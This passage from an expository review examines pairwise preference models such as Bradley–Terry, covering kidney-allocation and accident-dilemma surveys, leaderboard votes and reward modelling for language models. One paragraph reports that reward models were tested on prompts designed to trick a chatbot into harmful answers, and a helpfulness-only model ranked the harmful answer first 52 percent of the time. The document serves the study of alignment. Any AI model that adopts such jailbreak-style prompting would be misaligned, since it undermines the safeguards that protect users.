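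Freedman and colleagues did not test whether the scores predict anyone's further choices. The fitted strengths reproduce each patient's share of wins, but a Bradley–Terry fit does that by design. They call the work a proof of concept and advise against using these particular scores in a real exchange, where patients, donors and doctors should have a say. According to *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), the United States already uses similar scoring for lungs, ranking candidates by a weighted sum of their attributes, and is considering the same for hearts.

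### Asking the same person again

In the kidney survey, each person judged each pair once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, gave participants up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, including six that appeared every time with the patients and attributes in a new order. The larger of the two studies described patients by five attributes and analysed responses from 52 people.

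When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, people gave their usual answer at least 99 percent of the time. On three controversial pairs, the figure was 86 to 88 percent. This measure slightly overstates consistency, because someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would match their more frequent answer about 59 percent of the time. The spread of the results implies that two randomly chosen answers by the same person to the same controversial question would differ about a fifth of the time.

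One controversial pair split the group almost evenly, with 53 percent of all choices going to the first patient. But each person gave their own usual answer 86 percent of the time on average. If everyone had been wavering, that figure would have been close to the 59 percent expected from tossing a coin. Most of the split therefore came from lasting disagreement between people, which could not be inferred from the pooled count alone.

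Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave each attribute, and used the weights to score both patients in a pair. The smaller the gap between the scores, the less stable the person's answers were. Unusual answers also took longer, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair, so haste is an unlikely explanation. A person who changes their answer on a close pair may be indifferent between the patients, but the researchers point out that the choice still matters to the patients.

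They also fitted a separate model to each session and measured how often two models chose the same patient across all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 80 percent of pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 73 percent. This small gap may understate how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because each same-person model used only one session and so had more sampling error, while the models compared between people used all of each person's sessions. When the researchers simulated someone who applied a fixed rule without error, models from different sessions still agreed on only 89 percent of pairs.

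Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) followed up with a much larger group in *Moral Change or Noise?*. Of the 1,410 people who started, they analysed 404 who had completed three to five sessions. Patients now had eight attributes, and people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. They then trained a model on each person's choices. The models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people whose answers and fitted models both varied most than for the 147 steadiest.

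That gap alone doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed, since no model can predict random slips. Better evidence is that, for the least steady group, a model trained on one session usually made more errors the further ahead it had to predict. This would not happen if people were only slipping at a constant rate.

The steadier people changed too, relying increasingly on the attribute they considered most important. They may have grown tired and started to skip the others, in which case an analyst should trust their early answers, or they may have worked out what they really thought, in which case the analyst should trust the late ones. The choices look the same either way, so Keswani and colleagues conclude that analysts also need to ask people for their reasons.

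### How people reach their answers

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers interviewed 20 members of the US public while they chose between kidney patients. Many said that weighting each attribute and adding up the results came closest to what they were doing, but few described anything so regular. Half the participants used cut-offs or other uneven scales. For example, one saw no real difference between a patient with one dependent and a patient with two, because a child losing a parent was terrible either way. For others, dependents mattered only if the patient was young. Four people changed their minds about what was relevant while explaining it.

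One interviewee looked first at the years of life a transplant would add, and considered dependents only if the years were close. Tversky suspected that his students used the same rule. It can produce circular choices, which no weighted sum can reproduce.

Weighted sums nevertheless predict people's choices very well. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, compared many models on the data that Boerstler and colleagues collected. Their own model first transforms each attribute with a function fitted to the individual, which can be a step function, and then adds the results as a Bradley–Terry model would. The table shows how often four of the models correctly predicted choices that were not used to fit them. The simulated people followed cut-offs and other rules of thumb taken from the interviews.

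| Model | Four attributes | Five attributes | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |

For real people, the weighted sum did as well as any other model. Other models may have little room to improve on it, because people often depart from their own usual answers. The researchers also drew most pairs at random, and a cut-off rule and a weighted sum choose the same patient whenever one is clearly ahead, so many of the pairs may not have distinguished between the two.

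The two-stage model shows more about how someone decides than the weighted sum does. In one participant's model, the first dependent counted for far more than the second, and extra years of life mattered only if the patient had no dependents. The two-stage model predicted this person's choices 78 percent of the time, against 76 percent for the weighted sum, a difference well within the margin of error.

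The choice between them could still matter a great deal to a patient. If two candidates differ only in that one has two dependents and the other has one, a weighted sum always gives the kidney to the first, while the interviewee who treated dependents as a yes-or-no question would see a tie. A tie-breaking rule is meant to settle such cases, even though they are rare in a random test set.

### Accident dilemmas

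The Moral Machine website shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and asks which of two groups it should kill. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) reports that Edmond Awad, a co-author of the survey, said it was meant only to describe what people prefer. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, including Awad, used the survey's data to build a system that could decide for the car (*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, 2017). They intended the system only for cases in which the car can't avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it.

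The researchers had about 18.3 million choices from 1.3 million people. Each outcome had 23 features, such as whether the victims were passengers, whether they were crossing legally, and how many were children, athletes or dogs. For each voter, the researchers fitted a Thurstone Case V model in which utility was a weighted sum of the features. They then averaged the 1.3 million sets of weights into one, because a car that must react in a split second doesn't have time to run every voter's model.

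The last step, choosing an option, is easy with the averaged model. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that in a Case V or Plackett–Luce model, the option with the highest average utility wins under any voting rule that treats all options alike and never penalizes an option for moving up in someone's ranking. The Borda count and Copeland's method both meet these conditions, so they choose the same option. But the theorem covers only a single model. In a population with several distinct tastes, the two rules can pick different winners, and averaging the weights hides that disagreement.

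Averaging also gives more influence to people with strong or very consistent views. Suppose that 60 percent of voters favour swerving by 1 unit of utility and 40 percent oppose it by 2 units. The average is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so the car stays on course. If votes were instead predicted from each voter's model, the first group would choose to swerve 84 percent of the time and the second 2 percent, so swerving would get 51 percent of the vote.

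Such conflicts seem to be rare in the actual data. In 3,000 test cases, the averaged model chose the same outcome as a Borda count over the individual models 98.2 percent of the time with two options and 95.1 percent with ten. These figures show that the averaged model summarizes the fitted individual models well, but they do not measure how accurately those models represent the voters' preferences.

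There is reason to doubt the second, because the average voter made only about 14 choices, too few to determine 23 weights. Unless the questions overlap heavily, some set of weights will fit all 14 answers perfectly, and then no finite weights fit best, as in a Bradley–Terry model when one option wins every comparison. In the researchers' simulations with 20 features and five options, the models led to the right collective decision 75 percent of the time when fitted to 30 choices per voter, and 88 percent of the time when fitted to 100.

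Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 choices per voter may be too few, but expect much of the noise to cancel out over so many voters. That is plausible for random slips, but averaging would not remove a bias that most voters share. They also report that later work by Kim and others predicted choices better by assuming that the voters' weights come from a common distribution, so that each voter's model also uses information from the others. The choice of features is another weakness, because voters can use gender and profession to decide who dies, but the survey leaves out how likely each person is to be hurt.

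### Donated food and suspicious customers

Lee and others applied the same approach to a more practical problem in Pittsburgh, where the nonprofit 412 Food Rescue must decide which of several hundred organizations should receive each donation. Noothigattu and colleagues briefly describe the resulting system, WeBuildAI. The participants were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteer drivers and staff of the nonprofit. The researchers fitted a model to each person's choices, and each model's prediction counts as a vote on where a donation should go.

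Many of these voters answered as many as 100 questions, and their models predicted their choices with roughly 90 percent accuracy, about the same as for the kidney choices. The accident study has no such test of individual models. The accuracy is probably largely due to the number of answers. The voters also knew the subject from their own work and, according to the researchers, thought hard about their answers.

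In *Accurate, Data-Efficient Learning from Noisy, Choice-Based Labels for Inherent Risk Scoring*, Huang and Perez (2018) similarly used experts for a large financial institution that wanted to estimate which customers might launder money. Investigators disagree about what counts as "high risk", so the researchers showed them four imaginary customers at a time and asked only for the most and the least risky. A customer's score is its average over many groupings, with 1 point for being picked as the most risky and −1 for being picked as the least.

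They convert this average into a risk level by assuming how risk is distributed. If it is spread evenly from −1 to 1, a customer with risk y should average

((1 + y)/2)³ − ((1 − y)/2)³

The first term is the chance that the other three are all less risky, and the second is the chance that they are all more risky. A customer who averages 0.41 therefore has a risk of about 0.5. With 188 imaginary customers described by 24 features, the resulting model classified 89 percent of 52 test customers correctly. The standard error is about 4 percentage points because the test was so small.

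### Choices made by language models

Researchers have also put such questions to language models. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) tests whether these models show the disagreement and indecision that people show when allocating scarce medical resources. In 2025, Mazeika and others had each language model choose between pairs of outcomes, each described in a sentence or so. They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which every outcome has its own average utility and spread. Larger language models had fewer cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A), and the fitted utilities matched their choices better.

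A language model may favour whichever option comes first, so Mazeika and others asked each question in both orders and averaged the answers. Averaging keeps this bias from favouring either option, but it can still make a preference look weaker than it is. Suppose a model firmly prefers A to B but picks the first option automatically 80 percent of the time. It chooses A every time when A comes first and 20 percent of the time when B does, for an average of only 60 percent. If the model always picks the first option, the average is 50 percent, and the analyst can't tell whether it values both equally or never compared them.

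The wording of a question can also bias the answer. A forced choice doesn't allow "neither" or "equally good" as an answer, and averaging over two orders doesn't correct for a phrase that biases the answer in both. A consistent ranking doesn't rule out bias, because a tendency to favour some feature of the text, such as larger numbers, would also produce one. An analyst can test for this by rewording the options without changing their meaning and checking whether the ranking stays the same.

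### What made a domain easier or harder

The kidney survey was the easiest to analyse because it had so few possible patients that every participant could compare them all. The model therefore did not need to predict preferences about patients nobody had seen. However, a real exchange cannot treat everyone as either 30 or 70 years old. The accident study used 23 features and could cover far more situations, but each voter saw only a tiny sample of them.

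It also helped if the decision required only a ranking, as in breaking a tie between two patients. Deciding whether to save one patient or two others requires a measure of how much better one outcome is. Freedman and colleagues declined to use their scores for such decisions because they had never asked anyone a question of that kind.

An analyst can collect as many answers from a language model as the budget allows, so sampling error is a minor problem and the main difficulty is interpreting the answers. With people, repeating a question takes time and uses up goodwill, and the questions most worth repeating are those where the person finds the options nearly equal. Those answers are the most informative about how a person trades one attribute against another, but they also change from one day to the next.

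## What a Bradley–Terry fit recovers when its assumptions fail, from 2020

Freedman and colleagues fitted one Bradley–Terry model to the kidney choices of 289 people, who may not all share the same scores. Developers of language models do this on a much larger scale. They show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a reward model whose score differences predict the answers. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses without straying too far from its earlier behaviour. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, credit Christiano and others with introducing the approach and OpenAI's InstructGPT with demonstrating its potential. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model but still assumes Bradley–Terry choices. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation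 from Preference Data*, point out that many leaderboards that rank language models by people's votes, such as LM Arena, also rely on Bradley–Terry.

A Bradley–Terry fit produces scores even if no true scores exist. The scores satisfy Zermelo's equations, which set each option's expected wins equal to its actual wins. If people compare every pair equally often, an option with a higher score has more expected wins, so the fit ranks the options by total wins, which is the same as ranking them by Borda count.

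### Four conditions from the theory of voting

A fit that pools many people's answers works like an election. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia examined it as a voting rule in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (2020), using four conditions that people might want such a rule to meet.

| Condition | What it requires | Does the fit meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto efficiency | If A beats B more often than it loses, and has more wins and fewer losses than B against every other option, A does not score below B | Yes |
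| Monotonicity | An extra win for A over B never lowers A's score, or raises B's, relative to any other option | Yes |
| Pairwise majority consistency | If the majorities on all pairs agree with one ranking, the scores follow that ranking | No |
| Separability | If A scores above B in each of two data sets, A also scores above B in the combined data | No |

The answers are the same for Thurstone's Case V. Pareto efficiency holds because, if B had the higher score, swapping the two scores would make the data more probable, so the original scores could not have been the best fit.

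For the third condition, suppose A beats B by 3 votes to 2, A beats C by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 10 to 1. The majorities agree with the ranking A, B, C. But the Bradley–Terry scores are 0 for A, 0.32 for B and −1.26 for C, so B comes first because its large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. Noothigattu and colleagues randomly generated choice frequencies for three options, with majorities that agreed with one ranking, and the fit departed from that ranking 16.6 percent of the time. The rate may be higher or lower for real choice frequencies.

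Separability can fail when two groups compare different pairs. In the first group's data, A beats C by 6 to 4 and C beats B by 100 to 1. In the second group's data, A beats C by 6 to 4 and B beats A by 100 to 1. The fit scores A above C in each data set. But in the combined data the majorities form a cycle, and the fit ranks C first, B second and A last, which contradicts only the smallest majority, A's over C.

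Noothigattu and colleagues regard these failures as reasonable behaviour and think their results broadly support using the fit. Whether the failures are reasonable depends on who made the choices. Choosing B over C ten times in eleven suggests a strong preference if one person made all the choices, but if eleven people chose once each, the same split shows only that most of them prefer B, and each may care very little.

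### Hidden differences between people

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the model. Examples include who answered, their instructions and their mood. They prove that when there is hidden context and pairs are drawn uniformly at random, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count.

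Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Some users would benefit greatly from information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students, while the others would find it a small nuisance. Suppose 80 percent of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information and 20 percent gain 10. Showing it raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but when users compare responses with and without it, 80 percent prefer the one without. A chatbot trained with a reward model fitted to those choices learns not to mention the grant.

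The fit can depart from average utility even if the majority prefers the option with the higher average on every pair. In another of their examples, three groups assign these utilities:

| Group | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% of people | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% of people | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Average rate of winning | 60% | 65% | 25% |

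A beats each of B and C 60 percent of the time, and B beats C 90 percent of the time. These proportions are almost the same as in the example with 3–2, 3–2 and 10–1 votes, and B again comes first.

No other analysis of the same answers can reliably recover average utility, just as choice frequencies could not show which drink had the higher average utility for Mara. If half of a population gains 3 from switching from A to B and the other half loses 1, the answers split evenly and switching raises average utility by 1. If half gains 1 and the other half loses 3, the answers still split evenly, but switching lowers average utility by 1.

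The fit does rank options by average utility if the hidden context adds independent, identically distributed noise to every option's utility, as in Thurstone's Case V. It is debatable whether average utility is a better goal than the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and the Borda count gives those preferences less weight. But the Borda count gives raters a reason to answer strategically. A rater who wants B to win can help by choosing C over A, even if they prefer A to C.

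Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for these effects in comparisons in which raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness judgments scored the harmful answer above a safe one 52 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for a model trained only on the harmlessness judgments and 25 percent for one trained on both. The harmlessness model was no better than chance at recognizing helpful answers, so dropping the helpfulness judgments would not solve the problem.

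### How the choice of pairs changes the scores

The ranking may change if some options are compared more often than others, even though nobody's preferences change. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of people, each following a Bradley–Terry model.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
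|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for the first type | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility for the second type | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

Response 1 beats response 2 in 49.8 percent of comparisons, so they are nearly tied. But response 1 beats response 3 in 57 percent of comparisons, while response 2 beats response 3 in only 52 percent. The more often response 3 appears, the more the Bradley–Terry fit favors response 1 over response 2. If response 3 makes up 2 percent of the responses compared, and the other two are equally common, the fit ranks response 2 first. At 4 percent, it ranks response 1 first. The ranking would still depend on how often response 3 appears even if more comparisons were collected.

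The scores can also mislead when someone uses them to measure something other than how often an option wins. Suppose a ball always rolls to the left or right side of a table, each half the time. A judge sees where it went and picks the closer of two predictions. "Middle" beats "left" when the ball goes right, and beats "right" when it goes left. All three pairs split evenly, so a Bradley–Terry fit gives each outcome a probability of one third, although the ball never stops in the middle.

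In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) produced this effect with a language model that predicted what would happen when a simulated robot arm pushed a cube. The model's hazard probabilities were initially accurate to within 2.4 percentage points on average. Bradley-Terry training on a truthful judge's comparisons moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the simulated conditions. Training on the same comparisons with a method that accounted for the judge's rule moved 1.4 points or less onto those outcomes.

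### When comparison data fit a set of scores

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, ask what kinds of data fit the Bradley–Terry model. They start with records that developers collect, each containing a prompt, a winning response and a losing response. They prove that the model can represent the preferences exactly if, for each prompt, the winner and loser are statistically independent. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers.

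Suppose a developer generates artificial comparisons for one prompt. One program picks the winner, choosing A, B and C equally often. Another picks the loser, choosing A 1/7 of the time, B 2/7 and C 4/7. "A beats B" then appears with probability 1/3 × 2/7 and "B beats A" with probability 1/3 × 1/7, so A beats B at odds of 2 to 1. By the same calculation, B beats C at 2 to 1 and A beats C at 4 to 1. A Bradley–Terry model with strengths of 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C gives the same odds.

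Conversely, any choice probabilities that follow a Bradley–Terry model could have come from such a process. If a writer instead makes each winning response by editing the losing one, the two responses are not independent, and Pukdee and colleagues suggest that the model may then be misspecified.

When no scores fit exactly, the method finds the Bradley–Terry model whose choice probabilities are closest to the true ones. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the information lost by using one set of probabilities in place of another. Pairs that appear more often in the data get more weight. In a simulation with about 131,000 comparisons, the fitted choice probabilities were off by 2.8 percentage points on average when the data followed the model and by 6.6 points when they didn't. The scores approached the same values in both cases, so the fit didn't show whether the data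 followed the model.

Pukdee and colleagues also identify two properties that make scores easier to learn. The first is the margin, the gap between two responses' true scores. The model ranks the two responses correctly if the error in its estimate of the gap is smaller than the gap itself. The second is connectivity, which measures how informative the comparisons in the data are about the responses the model will later judge. For a plain list of options, a long chain of comparisons is less informative than a star because its connectivity is lower. Their upper bound on the error is inversely proportional to connectivity.

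They trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four data sets and tested every model on comparisons from one of those sets, UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margin but the highest connectivity, and its model was more accurate than those trained on the two safety-focused data sets. This fits the theory, but four data sets are weak evidence. PKU-SafeRLHF had much lower connectivity than HH-RLHF and a slightly smaller margin, yet its model was slightly more accurate. The UltraFeedback model had an advantage because its training data was the same kind as the test data. The correct answers for the test came from another reward model, so the accuracy figures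 don't measure how well the models predict human choices.

Even when true scores exist, a neural network can come close to the best possible training loss and still rank a pair wrongly, as Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove in *Mind the Gap*. This can happen when the network can barely separate two responses, because giving them equal scores then adds almost nothing to the loss. Mohri and Zhong propose training the network to keep a minimum gap between the winner's score and the loser's, with a smaller gap for responses that mean nearly the same thing.

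### Differences that people overlook

A vote can split evenly because two responses are equally good or because people fail to notice an important difference, such as a subtle factual error. A Bradley–Terry fit gives the responses similar scores in both cases. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, separates the two with a simple model:

log-odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × (value of A − value of B)

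The values are what the person would assign after careful thought. Attention is zero when nobody notices the difference and grows as the difference becomes easier to see. The default covers influences unrelated to value, such as the order of the responses or their formatting.

If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, the Bradley–Terry model holds, and attention only changes the scale of the scores. If attention varies between pairs, usually no set of scores fits. Under Xing's test, a set of scores fits if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every circle of options. This is the logarithmic form of the test that Alós-Ferrer and Mihm proved for Luce's rule. Mara's log-odds for the three drinks add up to 0.85, so she fails the test.

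Passing the test doesn't prove that the scores reflect value. If people have a constant bias towards concise answers, each answer's score can include the effect of that bias. The log-odds then add up to zero, but the scores may rank a worse answer first.

Variation in attention can even reverse a ranking in which every majority is correct. Suppose A, B and C have values of 2, 1 and 0. B and C share a layout, so B's advantage is easy to see, while A looks different and is hard to compare with either. In some small unit, the log-odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for A over C and 5 for B over C. For small log-odds and equally frequent comparisons, the fit is approximately a least-squares solution. As in Thurstone's procedure, each option's score is then the average of its log-odds against all three options, counting zero for itself:

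- A: (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2/3
- B: (−1 + 0 + 5)/3 = 4/3
- C: (−1 − 5 + 0)/3 = −2

B scores highest, although A is the best option and wins both of its comparisons. With a unit of 0.1, the choice probabilities are:

| Pair | Actual | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 52.5% | 48.4% |
| A over C | 52.5% | 56.6% |
| B over C | 62.2% | 58.2% |

The fit still reproduces each option's average win rate, but only by getting the win rate for every pair wrong by about 4 percentage points. For A and B, that error is large enough to change the winner.

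The choices don't identify attention and defaults, so estimating them along with the values can't correct the fit. Log-odds of 0.4 could come from a value difference of 0.4 with attention of 1, a difference of 4 with attention of 0.1, or no difference and a default of 0.4. Xing proves that for any values and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the choices exactly. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about planners and rewards has the same structure. Even without defaults, any values that agree with the majority on every pair can fit, because the attention on each pair can scale the value difference to match the log-odds.

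### Circles in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing applied the test for circles to votes from Chatbot Arena, now called LM Arena, where people compare the responses of two language models. Xing started with 57,477 votes, removed ties and pairs with fewer than 100 remaining votes, and kept only models that comparisons connected to each other. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models.

Circular patterns accounted for 4.2 percent of the variation in the log-odds. Sampling error alone would produce some circularity, so Xing simulated the votes 2,000 times from a fitted Bradley–Terry model. The simulated figure averaged 2.5 percent and exceeded 3.5 percent in one simulation in twenty. Under that model, the probability of a figure as high as the real one was 0.008. The excess remained significant when Xing changed the minimum number of votes per pair to 50 or 200.

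The votes therefore deviate slightly from a Bradley–Terry model. Xing estimates that giving each language model a single score loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, out of a maximum of 1 bit, after allowing for sampling error. For a leaderboard, a single score per model summarizes these votes well. The result is weak evidence about reward models, which have to score individual responses.

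It also doesn't show that inattention caused the circles. As Xing acknowledges, the votes combine many people and many prompts, which can produce circles even if each person is consistent, as with the customers who ranked three drinks. The excess was largest for coding prompts, where quality may be hardest to judge. That fits the attention model, but voters' needs may also vary more when they ask about code. The circles don't show that any individual voter has circular preferences either, which is what experiments with gambles try to find out.

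### What the remedies need

One option is a more flexible model of preferences. Raheja and Pochhi describe Nash learning, which estimates how often each response would beat each other response instead of giving each a score. It then searches for a way of answering that wins at least half the time against any alternative, like the von Neumann lottery over Tversky's gambles. This can handle circular preferences, but Xing points out that it learns what people chose, including any choices they made because they overlooked something.

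Frauen and colleagues let the analyst decide what the scores should mean, for example the average win rate or the share of time a random walk spends on each item, and estimate that quantity directly. The scores then have a clear meaning even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. The method requires each pair to have some chance of being compared on every kind of prompt, and the analyst still has to justify the choice of score.

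Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible scores for each response, which is wide when hidden context matters. One version of their method attributed 47 percent of the variation in scores to hidden context when the helpfulness and harmlessness judgments were combined, compared with 11 and 23 percent for the separate sets. Another version ranked the harmful answer higher 32 percent of the time when it compared average scores, and 13 percent when it compared the low end of each range. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66 percent. The method needs no record of who answered or why, but a developer must decide how cautious to be.

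If the hidden context is the person, developers can record who gave each answer. Shirali and colleagues show that even a second answer from the same person helps, because it reveals how much people differ, as the repeated kidney questions did. Developers can then correct approximately towards average utility.

An exact solution needs much more information. Shirali and colleagues found a way to train a language model directly on average utility when every group has judged every pair, but it uses only the pairs on which all groups agree. They prove that no direct training method can use the pairs on which groups disagree. The alternative is to fit a separate reward model for each group and average the scores, which takes more computation and storage. As in the accident study, averaging also gives more influence to groups that answer more consistently.

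Developers may not know which groups exist. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) therefore give each user a hidden variable that represents their tastes. Estimating that variable requires some of the user's own answers.

Asking for full rankings can reveal groups that pairwise answers hide. Thies and colleagues give an example in which two opposing camps split evenly on every pair, as would a population in which all rankings are equally common. A single ranking from each person would distinguish the two populations. Raheja and Pochhi report a proof that rankings of at least three responses are necessary to identify hidden types of raters. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, likewise argue that three-way preferences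 are needed. Ranking more responses requires raters to read more text for each judgment, which may reduce their attention to each response. Rankings also don't show how much each group cares unless the analyst assumes a form for the noise.

None of these methods can recover a difference that nobody noticed. Xing suggests improving the conditions for judging, for example by giving people more time, better information or help from an AI system. When attention is low, the information an answer gives about value grows with the square of attention, so doubling attention provides as much information as collecting four times as many answers. Even if raters needed twice as long per comparison to achieve this, the developer would need only half as much of their time as it would to collect the extra answers. It is unknown how much any of these changes would increase attention, and Xing leaves that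 to future experiments.
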